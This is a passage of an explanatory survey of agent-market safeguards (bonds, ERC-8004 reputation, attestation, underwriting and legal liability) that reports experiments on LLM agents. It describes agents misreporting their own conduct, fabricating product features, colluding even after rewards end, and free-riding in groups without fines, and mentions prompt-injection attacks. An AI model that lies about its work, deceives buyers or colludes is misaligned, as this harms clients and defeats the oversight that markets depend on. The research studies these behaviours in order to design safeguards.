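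Bonds can also lower the quality of honest work. In the model, an agent that always stays honest puts in less effort as the required bond rises, because extra business becomes less profitable. This is another reason to keep bonds as small as deterrence allows. The agent also puts in less effort as its score rises and more as its record deepens. All these results are theoretical, and Gatta and colleagues leave testing the model on data from agent markets to later work.

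### Selling a good name

A provider that can sell its name could have a reason to stay honest on its last job. Suppose a new name costs 67 in fees or dues. A buyer would then pay up to 67 for an established name with a clean record. If the sale happens in the period after the last job, it is worth 60 to the seller at the time of that job, as much as the seller could gain by cheating on it. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the prospect of a private sale keeps sellers honest until they leave.

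The buyer of an established name may be a cheat. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, studied firms whose only asset is a name. If customers cannot see a change of owner, names are always actively traded, and no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names. Buying a name is the only way for a bad firm to get a good reputation, which a good firm can earn by doing good work. In the running deal, an honest buyer would pay no more than 67 for an established name, since it could start afresh for that amount. A buyer that plans to take ten prepayments and disappear would collect 1,000, so it could outbid the honest one.

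Making sales visible may help. In Hakenes and Peitz's *Observable Reputation Trading*, customers see the change of owner and may leave. Reputations can still be sold, because good new owners buy from good old ones and keep their most valuable customers. Filipovich (2000), however, examined several economies with imperfectly informed buyers and found that trade in names did not improve outcomes and sometimes made them worse. Marvel and Ye (2008) argue in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* that good sellers are more likely to find a buyer when they retire, but that the trade in names lowers what their reputations earn them while they work.

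### What an ERC-8004 buyer receives

The first draft of *ERC-8004*, in August 2025, mentioned transferable tokens only as a possible future direction, but a later version adopted them. Ratings are tied to the agent's number, so they pass to whoever buys the token. The buyer can then edit the registration file to point to a completely different service.

The design lets a company sell a working product together with its customer history, and existing wallets and marketplaces can already handle the token. According to RNWY, a company that offers non-transferable identities, the deployed contract clears the agent's working wallet address when the token changes hands, so the new owner has to prove control of a wallet. This stops payments from going to the old wallet, but it doesn't reduce the score.

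Clients can at least check whether an identity has been transferred. A participant in the discussion *Add ERC 8217* reported that their service already follows transfer records in the registry without difficulty. A client could use such a service to discount ratings from before the latest transfer. This would sometimes be a mistake. For example, the platform that transferred 6,909 identities on Base to separate addresses may only have been delivering them to its users.

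Some sales do not change an agent's ERC-8004 ownership record. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* lets an owner tie an agent to another token, such as a digital collectible. Whoever buys that token gains control of the agent, so a client has to check who owns the token as well as the ERC-8004 record. An owner can also hand over the private key, or sell the company that holds it, without any transfer on the blockchain.

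*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would make an agent's main identity non-transferable to prevent a buyer from inheriting trust it did not earn. This would rule out resale and delegation by transfer, so the proposal suggests listing authorised operators in the agent's public file instead. It would also link an agent's separate identities on several blockchains and combine their ratings into one score. Penalties would remain in the score even if the agent later removed the link to the blockchain where it misbehaved.

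The scoring formula also makes newcomers build up their scores gradually. An agent with perfect ratings on one blockchain scores 4,000 out of 10,000 after one rating and 7,500 after 1,024. However, penalties attach to an account, so an owner can still escape them by opening a new account and starting over.

Owners of non-transferable tokens can still sell their keys. The seller may have kept a copy, and this risk to the buyer should lower the price. But a ban on open transfers could also lead owners to sell secretly, leaving clients unable to adjust to the change. RNWY suggests a compromise with two tokens, a transferable one for ownership and a non-transferable one for identity, much as a company's reputation is separate from its former chief executive's. Clients would benefit from knowing which token each rating described.

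### Proving which model runs and who owns it

A client could ask for evidence of which system is using a key. Secure hardware can sign an attestation, a statement of which program it is running. If the attestation includes fingerprints of the model, prompt and tools, the client can detect a change to any of them without reading the provider's private prompt. This would reveal the switch if a provider earned 100 good ratings and then moved to a worse model.

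The fingerprint would not show whether a change was an improvement, and fixing a spelling mistake changes it as much as replacing the model. Attestation is also hard for agents that use a commercial model over the internet. The agent's own hardware can prove which service it called, but not which model the service ran. A strict attestation rule would therefore shut out many honest agents, as well as small operators without the right hardware. Developers in the discussion of *ERC-8004* also reported that checking an attestation on a blockchain can easily exceed the limit on computation, and they recommended checking attestations in batches elsewhere.

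Linking an agent to a verified owner addresses fraud more directly, because the owner can no longer get a clean record by switching to a new key. Another participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion described ERC-8226, a draft in which a verified principal gives an agent authority limited in time, scope and amount. If the agent is sold, the buyer would need its own mandate.

Publicly linking an agent's key to a name raises a serious privacy objection, because a blockchain keeps the agent's payments permanently and the link could reveal years of purchases to competitors or a hostile government. Friedman and Resnick list whistleblowers, political dissidents and people with stigmatised illnesses among those who benefit from anonymity. Verification also excludes honest people whose documents the issuer does not accept, and it gives the issuer power over who may trade.

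For small jobs, these drawbacks seem hard to justify, and a modest fee or bond may be enough. For larger ones, a name issued only once per person offers some of the benefit of a verified owner with much less exposure. It prevents a cheat from returning under another trusted name. But because even the issuer cannot tell who holds the name, a client that has lost 100 has nobody to sue.

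## Whether language-model agents respond to reputation and penalties

Bonds, penalties and reputation scores deter cheating only if an agent's choices depend on the consequences. With the good verifier described earlier, a provider in the running deal that responds to incentives would cheat if its bond were 70 and deliver if it were 80. A language-model agent may not respond this way. Its actions depend on its training and the text in its context, so a bond reflected in neither cannot affect what it does. Researchers can test whether a model responds to a consequence by giving it the same choice with and without that consequence.

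### A donation game among strangers

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on eight models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, using a game with nine agents. In each round two agents meet, and one, the donor, can pay 1 to give the other 5. Each agent alternates between donor and recipient. Every pair meets exactly once over the 36 rounds, so a recipient can never return a favour to the same donor. Each agent decides four times whether to give. In the version with gossip, the recipient posts a message about the donor after each decision, and everyone can read it.

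Zhu and colleagues first work out what purely selfish agents would do. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody ever gives, by the same backward reasoning that ruins a provider with a known retirement date. Nobody gives in an endless game without gossip either, because the donor's future partners never learn what it did. Cooperation becomes possible if the game has no fixed end and everyone can see the record. Suppose agents stop giving once someone has refused. With *c* as the cost of giving, *b* as the benefit to the recipient and δ as the discount factor, a donor that gives can expect

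−*c* + δ*b* − δ²*c* + δ³*b* − … = (δ*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ²).

A donor that refuses gets nothing from then on, so giving is at least as good as refusing when the discount factor δ is at least *c*/*b*, which is 0.2 in this game. Most of the experiments used a δ of 0.99.

The same condition applies with gossip, provided that recipients tell the truth. In the proof, a message never changes its sender's own income, so recipients have no incentive either to lie or to be honest. It also remains an equilibrium for everyone to refuse to help. Like image scoring, the strategy in the proof penalises a donor for refusing to help a known cheat.

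### Eight models with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues ran each setting five times. The table shows how often donors gave.

| Model | No gossip, no fixed end | Gossip, no fixed end | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, no fixed end, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Selfish agents in theory* | 0% | Up to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
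| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

Six of the eight models never gave anything without gossip, but all eight gave at least 60% of the time with it. The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly behaved as the theory predicts. DeepSeek's reasoning mode gave every time when a good reputation was valuable, and never when the game had a known end or future payoffs counted for little.

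GPT-4o mini gave nearly every time in all three gossip settings, even where a selfish agent would refuse. Clients might welcome such a provider, but its generosity depends little on incentives, so a market's operators cannot rely on incentives to preserve it if someone changes the model's instructions.

The experiment makes it easy for agents to respond to reputation. The prompt described them as self-interested, rational and far-sighted. It also stated that the recipient's message about the donor would be permanent and visible to all future agents or, in the setting without gossip, that nobody else would find out what the donor did. The results therefore show that models act on a consequence stated in the prompt, but are weaker evidence that they would notice it for themselves. The prompt also explained how to check whether a strategy was an equilibrium. Removing that explanation left DeepSeek's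 reasoning mode and o4-mini at 100%, but Llama fell from 94% to 58% and Gemini rose from 60% to 91%. Some of these changes may be chance, since each setting had only five runs and the standard errors for Gemini and Qwen in the main gossip setting are 22 and 24 percentage points.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. Smaller models may follow the theory even less well. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a game where four players contribute to a shared pot. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they ignored which round they were in and did not start cheating in the last one. Teo contrasts this with Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which cooperation did collapse in the last round. The risk that an agent will cheat on a job it knows is its last therefore seems to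 depend on the model.

### Liars, colluders and signals without a meaning

When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never gave, the others gave it less and less as complaints accumulated. In another test, two colluding agents never gave, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The ordinary agents could compare the gossip with their own experience and discount messages that did not fit. However, this was a mild test because it included only two colluders, and one party can run thousands of identities.

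Some messages were false even without an attacker. A Gemini recipient thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had given nothing, and a Qwen recipient condemned a donor that had given. A ledger of ratings by language models would contain such mistakes as well as deliberate lies.

A harder test let donors publish their own accounts of what they had done. DeepSeek's reasoning mode still gave every time, and o4-mini gave 94% of the time. But Llama's rate of giving fell from 94% to 15%, Kimi's from 73% to 22%, and Qwen's from 69% to zero. One Qwen donor refused to give but reported that it had cooperated. It explained that neither side had a record yet, so no future punishment was credible. Agent registries offer the same opportunity to misreport because they let every provider describe itself.

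Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written messages with a bare 0 or 1. When the prompt did not explain the digits, o4-mini's rate of giving dropped from 98% to 20%, Llama's from 94% to 10% and Kimi's from 73% to 3%. One o4-mini donor refused to give on the grounds that an unexplained signal could bring it no reliable benefit. When the prompt explained that 1 meant approval, o4-mini's rate recovered to 99%, Llama's to 81% and Kimi's to 56%. This is a reason to worry about ERC-8004's mixed rating scales, because besides misleading clients, a number without an agreed meaning may fail to motivate providers.

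### Sellers under review

The experiment closest to the running deal is a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers. Each seller chooses high quality, which costs it 1, or low quality, which costs nothing. Each buyer can pay 3 for a customised product, pay 1 for a standard one, or refuse to buy. If the product is customised, low quality raises the seller's profit from 2 to 3 and cuts the buyer's gain from 3 to 0. In one version, buyers publish reviews.

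| Model | High quality, no reviews | High quality, with reviews | Customised purchases, no reviews | Customised purchases, with reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 11% | 99% | 8% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 26% | 99% | 15% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 80% | 1% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 82% | 83% | 27% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

Reviews made most models' sellers far more honest, but buyers did not always respond to the change. Among Kimi agents, almost all sellers delivered high quality, yet buyers still avoided the customised product most of the time. A market needs clients that respond to good records as well as providers that try to earn them.

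GPT-4o mini almost always donated in the donation game with gossip, but as a seller it usually chose low quality even when buyers could complain. Without gossip, o4-mini never donated, but as a seller it usually chose high quality without reviews. A model's behaviour in one game is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a client in another.

### Choosing partners and replacing agents

Participants in a real market can also avoid anyone they distrust. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents this choice in a system called RepuNet. Each of the 20 agents writes an opinion of its partners after dealing with them, can pass gossip to others, and decides whether to keep or cut each connection.

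The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. They also decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and traded in an investment game where one side could break its promise to share the proceeds. The table gives the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds of five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
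|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip adds little here because agents can judge partners from their own dealings with them. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, by contrast, no pair meets twice, so an agent knows only what others have written about its next partner.

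These rates mix two effects. Some agents may have behaved better to protect their reputations, while others lost their connections because they behaved badly. Ren and colleagues also instructed some agents to care about the common good, which favoured good behaviour from the start.

The main runs used GPT-4o mini, which Zhu and colleagues also tested. It cooperated 91% of the time in their prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end and no gossip, but 9% of the time in the version here without reputation or gossip. The two experiments used different payoffs, personalities in the prompts and chances of meeting again. Because the same model's results varied so much, neither figure can be used to predict how it would behave in a real market.

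In an older experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a donation game for 12 rounds. The richer half survived, and six new agents replaced the rest, writing their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten such generations, donations tended to grow among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and shrink among GPT-4o agents, while Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little overall. Even the Claude agents succeeded in cooperating in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, and in the other two it gave 44% and 47%. With so few runs, this difference may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that early habits matter a great deal in a market.

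### Agents that can punish

In the games described so far, an agent that cheats mainly loses future help. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents can impose fines. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds, and each copy receives 20 tokens per round. Whatever the members of a group contribute grows by 60% and is split equally among them. In a group of seven, a player gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

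Before contributing, each agent chooses one of two groups. In the sanctioning group, members can spend one token either to give another member one token or to take three from them. The other group has no rewards or fines. The prompt contains no goal and no instruction to be selfish.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
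|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier study | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | Close to 0% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models worse at cooperating. Zhu and colleagues reply that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives. The o1-mini results fit both views. The o1-mini agents mostly chose the group without fines, and one explained that it would earn the most by contributing nothing there, because nobody could enforce cooperation. This choice is bad for the group, but an agent that understood penalties would also make it. Providers that intend to cheat may likewise choose markets that require no bond.

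The experiment cannot show how much the fines deterred agents. Agents chose their own group, so those in the sanctioning group may have been more cooperative from the start. Llama and GPT-4o rarely or never punished others, so actual fines cannot explain why they contributed. The threat of a fine might explain it, but so might a general tendency to be helpful. A better test would assign agents to the two groups at random.

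Letting agents punish one another can also do harm. In a second version of their game, Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer on average than without the option, while Gemini agents punished in 14% and ended up much poorer. A market that lets agents fine one another directly would depend on their restraint, which is a reason to leave penalties to fixed rules or an independent verifier.

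### A penalty that agents notice

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied merchant agents that write product listings. An agent may invent features, such as waterproofing, to win sales from rivals. Even when told to be honest, agents under competitive pressure invented features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model.

The marketplace in the simulation cannot check the claims and sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. A penalty proportional to complaints would therefore hurt honest sellers too. Yang and colleagues lower a seller's reputation by

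*k*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *D* is the rate of complaints, *r* is the seller's current reputation between 0 and 1, and *k* sets the overall severity. In their setting τ is about 0.075, which forgives complaint rates up to 7.5%, and λ is about 3.6. With complaints at 17.5%, a seller with the worst reputation loses 0.1*k* and one with the best loses 0.46*k*. The extra severity offsets an assumption that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less often when misled. The marketplace cannot see which buyers were misled, so it has to assume the size of this effect.

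Agents fabricated much less when lying reduced their sales, but the penalty was not enough on its own. Whenever a seller's rating fell, a program added a short note to the agent's context, reminding it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. A placebo added at the same moments did not produce the same improvement. Explaining the rating rule in the prompt did not lead agents to correct themselves in the same way. Agents may therefore need feedback about a penalty when it occurs, even if their instructions already include the rule.

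An agent's memory can also keep it from responding to a change in incentives. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents learned to collude while they were rewarded for it. The agents, which ran on GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini models, then read a notice that ended the reward, but they kept colluding. Wiping both agents' memories at that point ended the collusion in every case. In a control test, agents with a record of mostly rejections switched to acceptance in 88 of 90 first decisions when the rule changed, so simple repetition does not explain the result. The experiment removed a reward instead of adding a penalty, and its pilot runs in market settings gave no usable result. Still, an agent with a profitable history of cheating might respond more slowly to a new bond than a copy of the same model without that history.

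Training could teach agents to respond correctly, but standard methods have trouble with reputation. Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to reward, to train agents that were not language models. The benefit of a good deed arrives only later, through other agents' opinions, and all four standard methods they tried produced agents that treated everyone alike. Agents trained with a method that traced this indirect effect through models of the other agents earned 99% of the reward that full cooperation would bring.

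The reputation and punishment games used simulated payoffs, and none tested a deposit that an agent's principal could lose. They are good evidence that many models respond to a reputation described in their prompt, but much weaker evidence that a real deposit would deter them.

### What a penalty can do when it doesn't deter

A penalty can work by deterrence, where the prospect of a loss changes the agent's decision. It can also work by selection, where it changes the mix of agents that stay in the market, or by giving principals a reason to take care before they deploy an agent. These other effects matter because deterrence fails in some common situations.

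A larger bond will not stop an agent from making honest mistakes, such as misreading its instructions and delivering a useless report. But bonds do make unreliable agents more expensive to run. Suppose one model fails on 5% of jobs and another on 20%, and the verifier takes a bond of 80 after 80% of failures and, wrongly, after 5% of successes. The less reliable model then costs its principal 9 more per job on average in lost bonds (0.15 × 0.75 × 80). The principal would pay up to 9 more per job for the better model, or else would have to charge more than its rivals.

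A third party may also have manipulated the agent, as in the AgentDojo tests described earlier. An agent following planted instructions may disregard any warning about its principal's bond, but the principal can still prepare for the attack. Suppose a filter costs 2 per job and reduces successful attacks from 10% of jobs to 2%. With the same verifier and a bond of 80, the filter saves the principal 4.80 per job, so it is worth buying. With a bond of 20, it saves only 1.20, which is less than it costs. With no bond, the client bears the loss, and the principal's only financial reason to buy the filter is its reputation.

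In other cases the agent can choose but doesn't take the loss into account. The principal loses the slashed bond, and the agent responsible may end its session without learning of it. The principal can state the size of the bond in the agent's instructions and report losses back to it, as Yang and colleagues' note does. The principal can also replace an agent that loses money, much as Vallinder and Hughes discarded the poorer half of each generation.

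When principals replace the agents that earn less, honest agents survive only if the bond condition holds. The agents don't have to calculate anything for this to happen. If the bond is too small or the verifier too weak, principals will keep the agents that cheat, perhaps without knowing why those agents earn more. Selection also takes time, and clients bear the losses until the dishonest agents are replaced. A principal has little reason to be careful with its agents if it can abandon one and launch another with almost nothing at stake.

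## Whether bonds and scores can replace an accountable owner

An ordinary business can't abandon its failures so easily, because customers and courts know who owns it. Some supporters of open agent markets think bonds and scores could make this knowledge unnecessary. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed nearly £50 million to research on how agents could coordinate securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* predicts that agents could make it far cheaper to find partners, negotiate and enforce agreements. According to the research funder Schmidt Sciences, the programme's thesis is that agents could make contracts at scale without intermediaries, which would preserve pluralism.

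Speed is the most obvious attraction. A smart contract can take a bond within minutes of a ruling, while a lawsuit can take months and cost more than most agent jobs are worth. The contract also works the same way wherever the principals live, so neither has to persuade a foreign court to enforce a judgment. There is also no operator who could shut out newcomers for competing with its own products. *AgentCity* adds that when agents belong to people in many jurisdictions, no single party has the authority to impose rules on all of them.

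These are strong arguments for a 26-cent search. For larger jobs, the case for replacing the owner holds only if someone can limit the possible damage in advance, anyone harmed can make a claim, someone can fund a large enough bond, and the penalty reaches the person who decides how the agent behaves.

### Damage of 10,000 and a bond of 500

In the running example, a client that buys a report can lose its 100 and usually little more. But Hua and colleagues write in *Quantifying Trust* that many agents need access to a codebase, passwords or a bank account before anyone can check their work. The possible damage is hard to limit in advance, so they expect sensible users to give such agents only low-stakes tasks. Clients can reduce the damage by restricting access, such as by giving the agent a copy of a database instead of the original. Tomašev and colleagues argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*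 that irreversible steps, such as sending an email, need stricter controls than reversible ones, such as drafting it. These restrictions make the first premise reasonable for some jobs, but they also prevent the agent from doing much of the work that requires access to valuable things.

Knowing the maximum damage doesn't help if the provider is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for the damage. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident as if it cost $30,000, so they may take too few precautions or take up an activity that does more harm than good.

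Suppose the running deal requires access to the client's customer database, and wiping it would cost the client 10,000. The chance of a wipe is 2% if the provider is careless and 0.1% if it spends 15 on backups and testing. The provider can post a bond of only 500, which it always loses if the database is wiped.

| Average per job | Careless provider | Careful provider |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on precautions | 0 | 15 |
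| Damage | 200 | 10 |
| Provider's loss of bond | 10 | 0.50 |
| Provider's profit | 30 | 24.50 |
| Combined gain of client and provider | −110 | 65 |

Precautions costing 15 would prevent 190 of damage, but the provider skips them because they would save it only 9.50. The provider also has a reason to take the job even when the damage outweighs the benefits, because most of the damage falls on the client.

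A bond of about 790 would make precautions worthwhile for the provider. A bond can therefore deter carelessness without covering the full damage, although a client that suffered the rare accident would still lose more than 9,000. Shavell finds that a rule that penalises only careless parties works better still, because taking care then removes all risk of a penalty. In this example, this rule would lower the necessary bond to 750, but the verifier would have to know whether the provider took precautions. Neither bond would stop a provider that could steal something worth 10,000 and disappear.

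### People outside the deal

Bonds negotiated between a client and a provider give outsiders little protection, even when the contract works well. The client in this example can claim the bond, but the customers in its database have no contract with the provider and may never find out which agent leaked their details. If a leak would cost those customers 10,000 and the client nothing, the client has no financial reason to demand a larger bond or pay extra for precautions.

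A contract could let anyone file a claim, but this would make the false claims and griefing described earlier much easier. Claimants would also have to show that this agent caused their loss.

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) design a scheme that does pay outsiders. People affected by an agent contribute money either to let it run or to stop it. For each side, the scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total, so many small contributors can outweigh a single rich one. Five supporters who pay 4 each count as 100, while one objector who pays 36 counts as 36. The party that deploys the agent also posts a bond. If the agent runs and a finding of harm survives any challenge, the bond goes to the people harmed.

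However, the money goes only to people who paid to object beforehand, so a victim who never heard of the agent gets nothing. As long as the agent stays within its authorised limits, the deployer also owes no more than the bond, so 9,500 of the damage in the database example would go unpaid. Chandra and colleagues intend the scheme for agents with an identifiable community and reversible effects, and exclude catastrophic harm. They prove that their rules give people certain incentives, but they did not test the scheme in a real community.

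### Who loses the money

The last premise is that the penalty reaches whoever decides how the agent behaves. Suppose outside investors fund four-fifths of a bond of 80 and cannot recover their money from the operator. If the operator cheats, it gains 60 and loses only 16 of its own money.

A rich principal can also avoid a large loss by running a hundred agents, each with its own bond of 500. Each victim can then claim at most 500, however much the principal owns. Companies use subsidiaries in a similar way, but a court can sometimes hold the parent company responsible.

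Subcontracting makes it even harder to direct the penalty at the right party. If a client hires agent A, which hires B, which hires C, a mistake by C may cost A its bond. A then has to recover the money from B, and B from C. Tomašev and colleagues warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that agents in a long chain may pass on a harmful request without questioning it. If A remains liable for everything below it, it has a reason to choose its subcontractors carefully, though A too may have only 500 to lose.

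### Underwriting and the Agentic Risk Standard

If the provider cannot fund a large enough bond, a richer underwriter could take on part of the risk in return for a premium. The underwriter promises its own money, whereas verifiable agent insurance pays claims from the provider's deposit. Hua and colleagues' Agentic Risk Standard, published in April 2026, sets out rules for underwriting. The following steps show how they apply to the currency exchange described earlier, in which a client converts $10.

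1. The client and provider sign an agreement, and the client places the $2 fee in escrow.
2. An underwriter assesses the job and asks for a premium of 20 cents from the client and collateral of $1 from the provider.
3. If both pay, the client is covered. If the provider refuses, a person can still approve the job, but the client then bears the whole risk.
4. The contract releases the $10, and the provider exchanges it and submits a receipt. If an agent is acting for the client, its human principal or the underwriter must also approve the release.
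5. An evaluator checks the result. If the job succeeded, the provider receives the fee and recovers its collateral. If it failed in a way that the policy covers, the client gets the fee back and the underwriter pays for the loss up to an agreed limit. The provider's collateral goes towards the payout.

If the whole $10 disappears, the underwriter loses $9 after taking the collateral. A premium of 20 cents therefore covers a failure rate of about 2.2%, before profit or expenses.

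Underwriting could also make the database job viable. If the underwriter can see that the provider takes precautions, the fair premium for the remaining 9,500 of damage is 9.50. For a careless provider it is 190, which exceeds the client's gain of 50, so clients would hire only careful providers. But if the underwriter can't tell them apart, a provider with cover still saves 15 by being careless and loses only 9.50 in expected collateral. An underwriter that foresees this charges everyone 190, so nobody buys cover.

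Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful if they can't. He notes that insurers can check for safety devices more easily than they can monitor behaviour. For example, an underwriter might confirm that an agent works on a backup copy, but have trouble judging how thoroughly the operator tests the agent.

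Insurance may have to be compulsory because a provider with little money has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 buys cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Hua and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having the client pay the premium. Clients who want cover can then get it, but nobody in the deal has a financial reason to insure outsiders.

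### What happened in the simulation

Hua and colleagues tested their standard on 5,000 simulated jobs in which the average chance of failure was 15%. When the premium equalled the underwriter's expected loss, about 45% of clients chose cover and clients' average losses fell by 61%. When the premium was twice the expected loss, 13% chose cover and average losses fell by 24%.

The underwriter finished the first of these tests with a deficit of 1,412. With a 10% markup, it finished 3,419 ahead. A premium equal to expected losses should break even over time, so the deficit may have been bad luck, but an underwriter without reserves still could not have paid every claim. The collateral also prevented roughly 15% to 20% of failures by stopping some risky jobs from going ahead.

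Underwriters that misjudged the risk did much worse. One that rated every job as safe attracted 82% of clients with its low premiums and lost 67,483. High demand for an underwriter's cover can therefore be a sign that its premiums are too low. Hua and colleagues conclude that estimating risk is the main difficulty, but their simulation cannot show how well anyone can do this because they chose the failure rates themselves.

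### When many agents share a flaw

The simulation also assumes that agents fail independently. But many agents run the same model, so a faulty update or a new prompt injection could affect all of them on the same day.

Suppose an underwriter covers 1,000 agents for 100 each, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. Claims average 1,000 a month. If the failures are independent, more than 20 agents will almost never fail in one month, so a fund of 2,000 is nearly always enough. If the agents always fail together, claims still average 1,000 a month, but they arrive as a single bill of 100,000 about once every eight years. If that bill comes in the first month, a fund of 2,000 pays each client 2% of its loss.

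The underwriter pays until its money runs out, and clients bear the remaining losses unless their providers posted collateral. The company that developed the model pays nothing unless a contract or the law makes it liable.

A market with fully funded bonds avoids this problem, because each agent's 100 is available whatever happens to the others. But this locks up 100,000 instead of 2,000. Insurance needs less capital because it is based on the assumption that most agents won't fail at once. Even full bonds could fall short if they were held in the market's own token, since a mass failure might make the token's price collapse.

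An underwriter can limit how much it insures on any one model and pass some of the risk to other insurers. To do this, it has to know which model each agent runs. If a few models dominate the market, the limits may leave many clients without cover.

A mass failure could also spread beyond agent markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated traders. It suggests partly insulating agent markets from the rest of the economy, perhaps by giving agents a separate currency and supervising its exchange for ordinary money. This might protect people outside the market, but clients inside it would still lose their money.

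### What a platform or a court adds

A platform that checks who owns each agent can stop an expelled cheat from returning under a new name, which makes the loss of future business a more reliable deterrent. It can also tell a victim whom to sue. Making the platform itself liable may also help. One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to a richer party with some control over the one causing harm, as the law does with employers. A platform that had to pay for the damage its agents caused would have a strong reason to screen them.

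The drawback is that the platform becomes a gatekeeper, which supporters of permissionless markets want to avoid. It can charge high fees or expel a competitor, so a provider that depends on one platform for its income has good reason to worry too.

| | Permissionless market | Platform with verified owners | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner can lose | Bond and score | Also access to the platform | Other property, and sometimes liberty |
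| Who can claim | Whoever the contract names | Whoever the platform's rules allow | Often outsiders as well |
| Main weakness | Small bonds and new names | The operator's power | The cost of finding and suing the owner |

Legal liability can reach assets that the owner never deposited, but the judgment-proof problem remains because an owner may also have too little money. Suppose the owner in the database example has 3,000 in total, and a victim has a one-in-five chance of finding the owner and winning in court. A successful lawsuit takes everything the owner has left.

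| Safeguard | Owner's average loss after an accident | What precautions save the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Bond of 500 | 500 | 9.50 |
| Lawsuit | 600 | 11.40 |
| Bond and lawsuit | 1,000 | 19.00 |

Precautions cost 15, so neither the bond nor a possible lawsuit is enough alone to make the owner take them, but the two together are. This is a good reason to treat bonds as an addition to the law. The bond pays quickly and with certainty, while a possible lawsuit puts the rest of the owner's property at risk.

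Shavell also considers criminal penalties and safety rules that apply before an activity begins. Both can influence people who have no money to lose. But criminal penalties require the authorities to find a person, and safety rules require someone who can stop an agent that breaks them.

### Proposals that combine the layers

Several proposals keep bonds or scores but connect them to outside authorities. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes giving each agent a persistent identifier. A marketplace could then issue signed credentials for completed work, and a later client would rely on them only if it trusted that marketplace. Regulators could revoke credentials, expel agents that broke the rules and perhaps outlaw deals with unregistered agents. Supervising agents would help monitor the market, because people can't follow thousands of transactions a second.

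In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the safeguards depend on the task. Clients could give strangers work that is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof. For open-ended research, they would need either expensive supervision or a provider they already trusted.

*AgentCity* combines stakes and reputation with identities that link agents to their owners. Agents write the rules for particular tasks as smart contracts, but only people can change the basic rules, such as the minimum stake. Software can freeze suspicious work immediately, and people decide on sanctions, which apply to the agent's owner.

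| Proposal | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| *Virtual Agent Economies* | Arguments for a design |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | Arguments for a framework |
| *Resourced Authority* | Mathematical proofs |
| Agentic Risk Standard | Simulation with assumed failure rates |
| *AgentCity* | Pre-registered experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents that share limited resources |

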